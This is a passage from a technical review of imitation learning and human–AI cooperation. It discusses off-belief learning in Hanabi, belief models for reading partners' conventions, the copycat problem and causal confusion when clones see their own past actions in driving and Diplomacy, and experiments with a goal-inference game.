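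Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Agents trained with copies of themselves use the light as a code, but some training runs settle on "on means cat" and others on "on means dog". About half of the pairs made from different runs scored 10, and the rest scored −10. Agents trained by off-belief learning removed the barrier and scored 5 with every partner. Agents that expected random play in the future as well ended the game.

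Hanabi has too many possible situations for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on games played by π₀ to predict a player's own hand. As the agent trains, it repeatedly samples a hand from this network's predictions and tries its action in an imagined game with that hand. A simulated partner replies using π₁, and the agent learns from the resulting reward while the real game continues in parallel. Letting π₀ play the opening moves instead would be inefficient, because random players rarely reach the positions that matter to good players.

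Researchers can repeat the procedure, replacing π₀ with the finished policy. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had produced them, so it assumes that its partner gives hints for sensible reasons. A level 3 agent interprets them as the actions of a level 2 agent, and so on. The table gives average scores out of 25 for two-player games with several partners. Other-Play is an earlier method that stops agents from building conventions on interchangeable features such as card colours. Rank Bot mainly uses number hints, Color Bot mainly uses colour hints, and Clone Bot imitates human players from an online platform.

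| Agent | Itself | Separately trained copy | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

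Level 1 scores nearly 21 points with a copy of itself while relying almost entirely on the literal content of hints. It also plays much better with Clone Bot than Other-Play does. Other-Play's high score with Rank Bot is expected because Rank Bot is one of the Other-Play agents.

Moving from level 1 to level 2 helps with every partner, so some inference from past actions is useful even with unfamiliar partners. Beyond level 2, the effect depends on the partner. By level 4, the score has risen by another three points with Color Bot but fallen by 1.5 with Rank Bot. Each level relies on stronger assumptions about why a partner acted, and Rank Bot's play apparently fits the assumptions at higher levels less well.

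The convention gap follows the same progression. Fukushima and colleagues paired the published off-belief agents with copies of themselves and found that the gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier going by literal content, but their plays failed less often, 2.4 per cent of the time at level 5 compared with 6.3 per cent at level 1.

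Interpreting a partner's actions literally can also mislead. When Fukushima and colleagues paired a level 1 agent with a level 5 agent, the level 1 agent's plays of unhinted cards failed 19.5 percentage points more often than expected from the literal content of the hints. The level 5 agent had probably withheld hints for a reason, which the level 1 agent did not take into account. Such plays were only 4 per cent of the level 1 agent's total, and the gap between its actual and expected failure rates across all plays was close to zero.

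Hu and colleagues prove that the same π₀ always leads to the same π₁ if the agent chooses actions with a small, fixed amount of randomness. In theory, two teams could therefore train compatible agents without meeting. Researchers usually test this by running the same code with different random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied details of the code for Other-Play and found almost identical average scores for pairs of agents from the same version (4.89) and from different versions (4.85). They tested only one environment and leave open whether the finding extends to off-belief learning.

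### The price of a fixed interpretation

An off-belief agent cannot learn a partner's conventions during a game. Even if the partner's hints plainly follow a different system, the agent keeps interpreting them as if π₀ had chosen them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people commonly adapt to each other and introduce new conventions as they play, and they think this will require fundamentally new methods.

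The method also needs players to take turns, because its result is no longer unique when both act at once. Hu and colleagues' counterexample is the same as one round of the Left/Right game. The players have no past actions to interpret, so the method amounts to ordinary self-play and may settle on either side. A designer can turn the game into a sequence of hidden moves, but the resulting policy may then depend on who moves first.

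Off-belief learning deals with what past actions imply about the hidden state of the game. In Overcooked, the cooks act simultaneously and nothing is hidden, so this part of the method does not apply. The agent would not learn which way its partner tends to walk around the counter. It would avoid the errors of BC3 and BC4 by ignoring the information Niemantsverdriet had hoped to use.

### Learning to interpret many conventions

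Muglich and colleagues leave agents free to develop conventions and train a separate model to interpret them. They start from the exact way to update a belief b about the full situation x after the partner takes action a and the player receives observation o:

new b(x) ∝ old b(x) × σ(a | x) × p(o | x, a)

The middle term is the probability that the partner would take this action in situation x. An agent can calculate this probability only if it knows the partner's policy σ. Off-belief learning replaces σ with π₀. Muglich and colleagues instead trained a transformer on games played by several different policies to predict a player's own cards. The same hint may mean different things in different games, so the model has to infer its meaning from the rest of the history.

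Muglich and colleagues used 13 agents trained with a self-play method called SAD and 12 trained with Other-Play. The SAD agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but only 6.26 with each other, so their conventions were largely incompatible. The Other-Play agents averaged 23.1 with copies of themselves and 16.88 with each other. They trained belief models on games played by one, six or twelve policies and tested them on policies left out of training. The models trained on several policies predicted the hidden cards almost as accurately as a model trained on the test policy itself.

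To see whether better beliefs also improved play, they trained agents to cooperate with six policies from a group and tested them with the rest. Some agents also received the internal state of a belief model trained on the same six policies. Adding this input raised the average score with the held-out SAD agents from 10.29 to 12.36. It also raised the score with the held-out Other-Play agents from 17.49 to 18.30, though the evidence for that improvement was weaker (p ≈ 0.06). Both versions had trained with the same partners, so the difference doesn't come from training with more of them.

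A belief model trained only on SAD games also helped agents play with held-out Other-Play agents, raising their score from 17.49 to 18.11. This is a harder test because the two groups use very different conventions. But the agents themselves had trained with six Other-Play agents, so only the belief model had no experience of the group.

Prediction improved much more than play. The belief model could interpret unfamiliar SAD agents almost as well as if it had trained on them, but the average score was still about half what those agents achieved with copies of themselves. An agent may interpret hints correctly and still be unable to give hints that its partner can interpret.

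The two papers' results don't show that either method is clearly better, since they test with different partners. Muglich and colleagues argue that the success of off-belief learning depends heavily on how closely the partner resembles the fixed policy the agent's beliefs are based on. Their own method depends on its training policies in a similar way. They suspect that a belief model transfers well if at least one of its training policies plays well with the new partner, or if there are enough training policies. Because a designer can't choose a policy that plays well with an unknown partner, Muglich and colleagues recommend training on more policies.

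## Is the damage done by the partner's actions or by the agent's own?

The past actions in Niemantsverdriet's experiment came from both cooks, so the agent misreading its partner is only one possible cause of the lower scores. The agent's own past actions can also mislead it with any partner, because those actions were a person's in the training data but are the agent's in play. Most of the relevant experiments involve simulated robots or driving. They provide strong evidence that conditioning on the agent's own past actions can hurt performance, but much less evidence about conditioning on the actions of others.

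### How small errors add up

Cloning is fragile even without history. Suppose that a clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each timestep while the game resembles the recordings, and that a game lasts T timesteps, each worth at most one point. A mistake may lead to a situation that no recorded player faced, and in the worst case the clone earns nothing from then on. A first mistake at timestep t then costs at most T − t + 1 points, so the expected loss is at most

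ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

This standard bound for behavioural cloning grows with the square of the game's length. A clone that errs once in a thousand timesteps could lose up to 80 points in a game of 400 timesteps and up to 320 in a game of 800. The worst case is often avoidable. If play always returns to normal within k timesteps of a mistake, the loss is at most about εTk, which grows only in proportion to the game's length. A cook who puts an onion on the wrong counter can recover in a few timesteps, but two cooks who block each other may stay stuck for the rest of the game.

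Including past actions in the agent's input makes it harder to recover from a mistake, because the mistake stays in the input for a while after the kitchen looks normal again.

### Clones that repeat themselves

People tend to repeat the same action for several timesteps in a row. A cook who stands still for 20 timesteps while the soup cooks and then walks off to serve it makes 20 choices after the first "stay". A clone that repeats the previous action predicts 19 of them correctly and misses only the move to serve the soup. Wen and colleagues expect the copycat problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the clone can easily recover past actions from its input. The input to BC3 and BC4 listed past actions, so they didn't have to recover them.

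To test for copying, Wen and colleagues used six simulated robots, including a walking figure and a running "cheetah". They removed velocities from the input, leaving only joint positions. The demonstrations came from agents trained by reinforcement learning with full information. A clone received the current and previous positions, from which it could infer its speed and its last action. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine.

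In all six tasks, this network predicted the clone's actions more accurately than the expert's. For the walking figure, its mean squared error was 0.0247 with the expert and 0.0046 with the clone; for a humanoid robot, the errors were 0.693 and 0.018. The clones were more repetitive than the experts they imitated. Clones whose actions were especially predictable also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward, although six tasks are too few to establish a correlation with confidence. One walking figure kept its right knee extended until it fell over, and some cheetahs never started to run.

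Even so, adding the previous frame raised the reward in five of the six tasks. The walking figure's average rose from 363 to 592, compared with 2,428 for the expert. The second frame gave the clones information about speed, which a single frame doesn't show, but copying cancelled part of the benefit. An Overcooked agent already sees the whole kitchen, so its own last moves add less useful information to offset the harm from copying.

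Copying is a special case of the causal confusion that de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They imagine a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on pictures that include the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it never brakes. Causal confusion can also occur when the input contains no history. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may come to rely on the bowl, which causes trouble if someone moves it.

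De Haan and colleagues deliberately created the problem by adding the previous action to the input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The comparison clones had the same networks and demonstrations but received either random noise in place of the previous action or the original images. All of the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison clones, or never did. In Pong, they earned less reward despite having lower prediction loss.

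de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues for a simulated car in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. With the car's own past positions as input, the clone predicted held-out driving better, but it averaged 2.94 interventions and 6.49 collisions. Without them it averaged 1.30 and 3.38. The spread between runs was wide, particularly for collisions.

### An agent's own actions as evidence

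*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that copying can occur even when the clone models the recordings perfectly, not just when the network is small or data are scarce. The problem arises when the expert knew something that the clone doesn't. Suppose that one of two boxes holds a prize, and the expert, who knows which, always opens that one. In the recordings, the choice of box reveals where the prize is. A clone that doesn't know this in advance has to pick at random, and a correct model of the recordings then implies that the prize is in whichever box it picked.

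The mistake lies in treating a self-chosen action like an action by the expert. If θ is the hidden variable, a is the action and o is what the agent observes afterwards, ordinary conditioning gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

The middle term, P(a | θ), is correct only if whoever chose a knew θ. An agent that did not know θ should treat its action as an intervention, written do(a), and leave the term out:

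P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

In the words of Ortega and colleagues, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

They tried both formulas on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Under the first formula, pulling arm 3 multiplies the odds that it is the best arm, compared with any other, by six. If the pull pays nothing, those odds are divided by three, so a failed pull still doubles them overall. In one run of 20 rounds, the imitator pulled arm 3, a wrong arm, 19 times. It settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. With the second formula, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs.

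In cooperative play, the hidden variable can be the pair's convention. In the invented game of Left and Right, each player departs from that convention 10 per cent of the time. A clone that sees every past action of both players gives its own moves the same weight as its partner's as evidence of the convention. If its partner keeps left, then in one game in ten the two players both choose Right before they both choose Left, and the clone wrongly infers that the pair keeps right.

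From then on, the clone plays Right about 90 per cent of the time and the partner plays Left just as often, so the two actions usually cancel out in the clone's calculation. Only about one round in ten moves the odds towards the truth, and nearly as many move them further away. The clone can therefore stay wrong for a very long time, even with a partner who behaves exactly like the people in the recordings. If it ignored its own actions, the partner's next few moves would almost always correct it.

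The two kinds of evidence are equally strong in this game, but small changes in their strength can matter a great deal. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied a similar five-armed problem in which the learner receives unreliable feedback about each pull. They varied the expert's error rate and the reliability of the feedback. Learners that treated their own actions as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. Learners that did not matched the expert for some settings and failed completely for neighbouring ones. When they failed, they kept pulling the first arm they had tried and were right one time in five, even after 2,000 rounds. A less accurate expert was easier to imitate, because its choices were weaker evidence and so the learner relied less on its own choices as evidence.

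Swamy and colleagues also prove a more general result about imitating an expert who knows a hidden variable that the history gradually reveals. A learner that trains on its own play can eventually match the expert's average reward if its errors fade over time and the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. For cloning, the bound on the loss adds up errors from the whole episode, including those made before the learner could infer the hidden variable. In some problems the actual loss is about as large as this bound, so early mistakes can spoil the rest of the episode.

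They tested the theory with a simulated cheetah that had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the speed, and the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Adding the last five timesteps of observations and actions lowered the clone's reward. It caused no sharp decline for DAgger, a method that lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in the situations that result. The pattern was the same in a second task with a four-legged robot. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, however, adding history raised a cheetah clone's reward from −38 to 820. That clone lacked only its current speed, which it could infer from two successive frames. A hidden target, which is more like a partner's convention, takes longer to infer, so the clone's own early actions have more time to mislead it.

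### When the partner reacts

Ortega and colleagues count other players as part of the environment, so a partner's actions are observations and legitimate evidence. This rules out one way those actions could cause the damage. The partner chose its moves knowing its own habits, so its moves reveal those habits in a way that the agent's moves cannot.

The corrected formula still includes the agent's own actions, in the term P(o | θ, a), because what a partner does depends on what the agent has just done. For example, if a cook steps aside, an observer needs to know whether the agent was standing in the doorway to tell whether the cook was making room or going that way anyway. Treating an action as an intervention is therefore different from deleting it from the input. Deleting the agent's own actions removes a source of false evidence, but may also make the partner's responses harder to interpret.

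Another problem is that the term has to come from data. The recordings show how people respond to other people, but a clone does things that people don't. If the clone walks back and forth in front of the pot, a human partner may stop and wait for it to finish. In the recordings, a partner who stood still may usually have been waiting for soup. The agent's mistake then affects its own input through a partner action that looks normal. An agent that receives only its partner's actions is equally vulnerable to this. The argument also doesn't help with a partner whose type is missing from the recordings.

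Guo, Jing and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, rely on the opposite assumption about driving, that other people absorb a planner's mistakes. Let e be the car's deviation from where the human driver would be, and c the resulting deviation of everything around it. Near the human's route, they approximate the surroundings one timestep later as

c′ = Ac + Be

Other drivers recover from disturbances, so A shrinks old deviations, and B is small because one car has limited influence on the rest. If a planner's only input is its surroundings, then e = Kc and c′ = (A + BK)c. Deviations die out as long as the planner isn't too sensitive (K is small). If a planner instead adds a correction to its own position, then e′ = (I + K)e. The identity matrix I carries the old deviation forward in full, so a small K doesn't guarantee that it shrinks.

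The argument assumes that the partner will recover when the agent blocks its way. People usually walk around the agent, but another imitation agent can get stuck, and a self-play agent with the opposite traffic convention can keep colliding with it. The assumption is least safe with unfamiliar partners.

### Planners with and without their own past

The two histories are easiest to separate in driving, because engineers usually encode the car's own motion separately from that of other road users. Current systems still rely heavily on the car's own history. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a driving model that produces written reasoning along with its plan. On 120 clips, removing the car's own history changed the planned forward motion about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was similar on 120 clips of unusual events such as roadworks. The cameras had much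 more relative influence on sideways motion. These figures measure how strongly the plan depends on each input, not whether that dependence causes accidents.

*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on driving using nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings of city traffic. The experiment varied only the information the planner had about its own car. Every version also had up to two seconds of other road users' past movements. Each planner received three scores from 0 to 100. The open-loop score compares the plan with what the human driver did. The other two scores come from driving in simulation, one among cars that replay their recorded routes and the other among cars that react to the planner's car by a fixed rule.

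| What the planner knows about its own car | Open-loop | Others replay | Others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past and present motion | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Present position, heading, speed, acceleration and steering | 88.45 | 83.32 | 77.52 |
| Present position and heading | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |

Removing the car's own past from the input worsened prediction by less than two points and improved driving by 18 to 22 points. The planner that drove best was also the worst at prediction. The past of other road users was in the input throughout, so the car's own past must account for the difference.

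Guo and colleagues found the same on another large driving dataset. Their planner, which receives the past positions of other road users but not its own, collided in 3.3 per cent of test scenes. When they added its own past positions, it collided in 20.3 per cent, and the share of scenes in which it strayed more than two metres from the human's path rose from 0.6 to 19.2 per cent. A planner can also infer its own motion if the car is always at the origin of the coordinate system, so they added random noise to the origin. Without the noise, collisions rose to 7.1 per cent.

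Both experiments show that a clone can drive well while seeing other people's past, but not that seeing it helps. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) offers more direct evidence because it varies the history of other road users and the planner's own history separately. Its planner did best with six past timesteps of other road users' motion and three of its own plans, so both histories were of some use on its measures. *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024) reports better simulated driving after removing every vehicle's past at once. The version with full history accelerated or braked too much, which suggests that vehicles were copying their own motion, but the experiment doesn't show how much each history contributed. *Not All History Helps* (2026) found no consistent gain from a longer window and recommends selecting only the recent history that still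 fits the car's current motion.

The cars that react by a fixed rule are the closest these tests come to an unfamiliar partner, because the recorded drivers followed no such rule. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, compared four recent cloned planners on nuPlan. All four scored 7 to 11 points lower when the other cars reacted than when those cars replayed their recorded routes. Canevaro and colleagues suspect that the clones had learned to rely on cues from other vehicles that hold only while those vehicles follow the recording. Niemantsverdriet gives the same explanation for Overcooked.

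Some of the clones' losses may have occurred because their routes no longer suited the traffic, rather than because they misread other cars. Cheng and colleagues also tested a "planner" that repeats the human driver's recorded route. It scored 96.6 when other cars replayed their routes and 77.4 when they reacted. It had no input from other cars, so its score fell because a route that suited the original traffic no longer suited the new traffic. The planner with its own past in the input lost only about a point when others reacted, perhaps because it was already driving badly.

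### Remedies and what they cost

Leaving out the agent's own past is the simplest remedy, and it would be easy to try with clones in Overcooked, since Laidlaw and Dragan's reward-trained agents already did without it. In driving, leaving it out makes the ride less smooth. Guo and colleagues' planner exceeded their limit for comfortable acceleration in 4.3 per cent of timesteps without its own past and 0.6 per cent with it. *GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that a planner without history failed in turns, although a target speed mattered more for successful driving overall.

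An agent's record of its own past can also help it finish what it started. *LHPF* (2024) describes a planner that begins to overtake, drifts slightly off course and then abandons the manoeuvre because it has no record of its intention. Adding its earlier plans to the input gave a score of 81.25 in tests where other cars react, which the paper reports as the best for a purely learned planner. A plan contains more information than a past action because it includes where the car was going. Partners may also benefit from consistency. In the game of Left and Right, a clone that sees only its own last action repeats it 82 per cent of the time. A partner who always copies the clone's previous move therefore matches it in 82 per cent of rounds, compared with half for a memoryless clone.

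A designer who wants to keep some of this information can hide it at random during training, so that the network learns to manage without it. Guo and colleagues reduced collisions from 20.3 to 14.1 per cent by hiding the car's past half of the time, but the rate was only 3.3 per cent when they left the past out entirely. Wen and colleagues found that hiding the earlier frame at random gave a lower reward than ordinary cloning with history in five of six tasks. Cheng and colleagues had more success when they hid only the car's present speed, acceleration and steering. Their planner's score among reacting cars rose from 74.8 to 80.6, while its open-loop score fell by 1.5 points. In a cooperative game, the designer should hide the agent's own actions separately from the partner's, because hiding both also discards what the partner has revealed.

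Wen and colleagues prefer to remove the harmful information inside the network. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the input into a summary, and another part chooses the action from it. A third network, the adversary, is trained to recover the previous action from the summary, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove much of what predicts the next one, because the two are so similar, so they also give the adversary the correct next action. Training then pushes the encoder to remove only what the previous action does not share with the next.

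When it also penalized the amount of information in the summary, the method raised the one-legged hopper's average reward from 293 to 1,086 and the walking figure's from 592 to 1,296. With the adversary alone, the hopper earned 683, although its error in predicting the expert's next action was more than ten times the ordinary clone's. The humanoid gained little, reaching 671 compared with the expert's 4,963, and the improvement with image inputs was not significant.

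The method requires the designer to know in advance which information is harmful. This is harder to specify with a partner, because the partner's reply often reveals what the agent just did. An encoder that hides every trace of the agent's last move could also hide part of the reply.

Extra prediction tasks take the opposite approach and give the network more to learn from the past. Guo and colleagues trained their planner to predict the human's route from each earlier timestep in the window as well as from the present one. Without this task, the collision rate rose from 3.3 to 4.6 per cent. The planner did not receive its own past as input, so this result is only weak evidence about whether such a task would stop an agent from copying its own past actions when it can see them.

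Corrective data from the learner's own play addresses the cause most directly, and Swamy and colleagues argue that methods without it can offer no strong guarantee. Collecting it can require many questions to the expert. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, DAgger brought the walking figure to a score of 2,170 with 1,000 questions, but the humanoid reached only 812 after 500,000. de Haan and colleagues reduced the amount of data needed by training one network that works with any subset of its inputs and then trying different subsets in the task itself. In the two control tasks, a few dozen episodes were enough to find a subset without the previous action. In a cooperative game, these trials would require a partner, and the inputs that work best with one partner may not work best with another.

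Canevaro and colleagues train a planner without querying an expert. It drives in simulation and earns reward for staying close to the recorded human's position and speed. On the nuPlan test set, among reacting cars, it scored 86.5, while the same network trained by cloning scored 32.4. Information about the car's own present speed, acceleration and steering helped this planner, although it hurts clones, one of which lost nearly ten points when given it. Information about an agent's own state is therefore not always harmful, and may become useful once the agent has practised with the consequences of its own actions.

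During this training, the other cars replay their recorded routes. Canevaro and colleagues had to do this because once other drivers react, the recorded human's route is no longer a guide to what the planner should do. The simplification is tolerable in traffic, since most cars do not depend on the planner for their next move. In Overcooked, however, a recorded cook would keep delivering onions to a pot that the agent had failed to empty. Collecting corrective data for Overcooked therefore requires a partner who responds, and either a person who can say what they would have done or a reward that replaces the recordings.

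## Does the harm disappear with much more human data?

Niemantsverdriet suspected that a shortage of data had contributed to his results, since each of his agents learned from only six to nine games. Diplomacy researchers have had more than 100,000 human games since 2019. If scarce data were the only problem, a clone trained on that many games should play no worse when it takes recent orders as input.

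### What recent orders add to prediction

Paquette and colleagues collected 156,468 games. Of these, 33,279 were no-press games, and in about two thirds the players could exchange private messages, which the dataset leaves out. The accuracy of DipNet, the clone they trained on these games, fell by only one percentage point when it was given the board without the previous orders.

The loss was larger for support orders, one of the main ways players help each other. DipNet chooses a player's orders one unit at a time. For the first unit, it predicted support orders correctly 40.3 per cent of the time with the previous orders and 38.5 per cent without them. For the 16th unit, the figures were 32.2 and 25.9 per cent. Only a player who is close to winning has 16 units, so the larger difference comes from an unusual part of the data. Both comparisons measure prediction accuracy, so they don't show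 how a clone without the previous orders would play.

### Better prediction and a lower score

Anthony and colleagues rebuilt DipNet and changed it in three steps. Their training set held 116,275 games, 96,252 with messages between players ("press") and 20,023 without, and they sampled the two kinds equally. After each step, they measured how many orders the clone predicted correctly and how one copy of it scored against six DipNet agents. Seven evenly matched players would average 14.3 per cent each.

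| Version of the clone | Accuracy, press games (%) | Accuracy, no-press games (%) | Score among six DipNet agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet, rebuilt | 56.35 | 58.03 | 15.99 |
| With a new encoder | 59.08 | 60.32 | 16.75 |
| With a new encoder and decoder | 60.08 | 61.97 | 17.71 |
| The same, with a different record of the past | 60.68 | 62.46 | 13.30 |

The first two changes, to the parts of the network that read the board and write the orders, raised both accuracy and score. The last change raised accuracy by about another half point, but the score fell by 4.4 points, to less than an equal share.

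Both clones received a record of the past, including the one in the paper's last row, which is labeled "alliance features" with a minus sign. The alliance features are DipNet's own summary of the previous orders, and Anthony and colleagues replaced them with the previous board and a learned encoding of the orders themselves. The clone with the lower score received the fuller and rawer record. The experiment therefore compares two records of the past, and a Diplomacy clone with no record at all might do better or worse than either.

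The final clone was also the weaker player in other matches in the same paper. It scored 12.6 per cent against six original DipNet agents, while one original DipNet agent scored 16.3 per cent against six clones. When six clones played one DipNet agent in the stepwise test, their average fell only from 14.33 to 14.25 per cent. That average is a much less sensitive measure, because the lone opponent has to gain six points to lower it by one.

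The DipNet agents had learned from the same collection of human games, so they were fairly familiar partners. The score fell anyway, much as BC3's did with the human proxy in Overcooked.

### Players who had left the game

The clone with the rawer history also failed to win 0.84 per cent of its games against six players who moved at random, whereas the other versions won all of theirs. Anthony and colleagues found that in the games it didn't win, the clone kept ordering all its units to hold their positions until the game reached its 50-year limit.

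Anthony and colleagues traced this to the recorded games. People sometimes abandon a game of Diplomacy, and a unit that receives no order holds by default, so an absent player appears in the data as one who holds with every unit until the end. They suggest that giving the network a record of the past made this pattern easier for it to represent and reproduce.

Such a pattern can raise a clone's accuracy and lower its score. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of recorded turns belong to absent players and that each absence lasts 20 turns. A clone that cannot tell absent players from present ones holds with every unit on about one turn in 50 and loses little time by doing so. A clone that sees the previous orders learns that one such turn nearly always follows another. It predicts 19 of every 20 correctly, which adds almost two percentage points to its accuracy. In play, it holds equally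 often overall but for 20 turns in a row, during which a competent opponent will take its territory.

This is the copycat problem again, because the clone is continuing its own past orders, not misreading another player's. Ten times as many games would contain ten times as many absent players, so the clone would learn the pattern more reliably.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Anthony and colleagues removed games with non-standard maps or rules and games that their software could not replay, but they had no rule for abandoned games and did not report training a clone without them. They trained only on players who finished with at least seven supply centres, so any absent players in the data had left from fairly strong positions. DipNet's alliance features also record whether a unit held, so the earlier clones could have learned the same habit. Idle turns may not account for all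 4.4 points. But a random opponent seldom punishes idleness, so the clone may have had many more idle spells than one would infer from the 0.84 per cent.

The missing messages may have caused a similar problem. Half of the training examples came from games in which players could agree on plans in private. In those games, an order to support a neighbour was often a sign that the two players had made a deal. A clone that gives such an order by chance may then act as if it had a deal too. Ortega and colleagues describe this kind of error in agents that treat their own actions as evidence. More games of this kind would not help, because the messages are missing from all of them.

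Anthony and colleagues kept the rawer record despite the lower score because they valued accurate imitation most. They wanted to improve the clone by reinforcement learning, and each round of their method trains a network to imitate improved play. They also expected the improvement step to remove the idle turns. This step samples several sets of orders from the clone, estimates how each would fare against sampled orders from the other players, and picks the best.

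Applying the step to the clone once did not help. The resulting agent scored 12.5 per cent against six original DipNet agents, and Anthony and colleagues suspect that value estimates learned from human games were inaccurate for games between networks. Many rounds of play and retraining helped, and the three agents they studied most closely scored between 19.4 and 26.4 per cent in the same test. Their networks still received the previous board and the raw orders, so these inputs don't prevent an agent from playing well once it has learned from the results of its own play.

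### The same record without the loss

Gray and colleagues adopted Anthony and colleagues' changes to the encoder, which included giving it the previous board and a learned summary of all orders since the last movement phase. Their clone did no worse than DipNet. They squared each player's number of supply centres and scored the player by its share of the total, so an equal share is again one seventh, or 0.143. Against six original DipNet agents, the clone with the new encoder scored 0.150 in one setting and 0.198 in another.

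The settings differed in temperature, which controls how often an agent chooses improbable orders. The higher score came at the lower temperature, at which every player nearly always chose its most probable orders. A clone playing this way would rarely start an idle spell by accident, which could be one reason Gray and colleagues saw no loss. They also kept DipNet's type of decoder and randomly switched off part of the encoder during training, which discourages a network from depending on any single cue. Because they introduced the encoder changes together, their result shows that a clone can receive raw orders and still outscore DipNet, but not that the orders helped.

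Gray and colleagues next switched to a smaller dataset of 46,148 games from a single website, where they could identify and rate the players. They trained the final clone only on the moves of players with above-average ratings. The switch raised the score from 0.150 to 0.175 at the higher temperature and from 0.198 to 0.206 at the lower one. Better players presumably abandon fewer games, although Gray and colleagues don't give this as their reason. The choice of players to imitate affected the clone's score more here than the number of games did.

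Even the improved clone had habits that a person could learn to exploit. With each of the seven countries, an expert played five games against six copies of DipNet, then five against six of the improved clone, and finally five against six of SearchBot, which adds search to that clone. The expert's average score fell from 39.1 per cent against DipNet to 22.5 per cent against the improved clone and 5.7 per cent against SearchBot. Practice cannot explain the decline, since it would have helped most in the later games.

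On each turn, SearchBot takes the orders to which the clone assigns the highest probability for each player. It then searches these for an equilibrium, assuming that everyone plays like the clone afterwards. In an equilibrium, no player would gain much by changing only their own orders. Even with only two candidate actions to choose from, SearchBot scored far more than the clone alone, so good orders were usually near the top of the clone's list. In 116 anonymous games with people, SearchBot's average score was 26.6 per cent.

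If anything, Gray and colleagues worry that their agent, SearchBot, sees too little of the past. Late in the game, when the other players must unite to stop a leader, SearchBot sometimes keeps attacking its potential allies. One possible reason they give is that its network sees only the board and the latest actions, which may not be enough to predict well how players will respond to an attack. They also confirmed that in some positions SearchBot failed because none of its candidate actions could have prevented the loss.

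### Reading a partner's goal

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* also trained its clones on a larger dataset. In the main game, a person and an AI agent move around an 8-by-8 grid, and each can reach one star and one triangle. They earn points if both reach the same kind of goal without colliding. The researchers trained the clone for this game on about 136,000 decisions by 152 people, roughly nine times as many decisions as Niemantsverdriet had for a typical kitchen. Given the current layout and the person's goal, the clone predicted 79 per cent of the moves of people it had not trained on.

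Adding both players' past actions to the input improved prediction further, but the paper reports no games played by that version. Its simulations tested a different way of using past actions. One simulated person was the clone, which ignored its partner's goal. The other used Bayes' rule to infer the partner's goal from the partner's moves, assuming that the partner moved as the clone would, and then acted on that inference.

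| AI partner | Simulated person without inference | Simulated person with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with copies of itself | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Trained with a varied population (FCP) | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Trained with a varied population (MEP) | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Trained with the first simulated person | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Trained with the second simulated person | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Conditioning the agent on its partner's past moves raised the average result with all five partners. The first three had trained without human data, so the agent could infer their goals even though it interpreted their moves as a person's. This is easy in this game because a partner has only two possible goals, almost any sensible player approaches its goal step by step, and the researchers left out layouts in which a player's two goals were close together.

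In a simpler game on a smaller grid, the inference lowered the result with one of three partners, from 0.76 to 0.73. That partner had trained with the first simulated person, so it had learned to adapt to someone who did not adapt in return. When it played with the second simulated person, the two may have waited for each other to commit, or each may have followed a goal the other was about to give up.

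Real people also seem to respond to a partner's moves. When 400 new participants played with the five agents, the clone predicted 61 per cent of their moves when given a random goal and 73 per cent when given the inferred goal.

BC3 and BC4 received ten past actions and had to learn from a few games what those actions meant. Here the designers decided in advance that the partner's moves matter only as evidence of its goal, which leaves one probability to estimate. The agent's own past moves aren't part of that evidence, so it cannot copy them. A designer can do this only by knowing beforehand which differences between partners matter, and in Overcooked these include traffic directions, favourite pots and habits of waiting.

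### Training for reward without losing the human style

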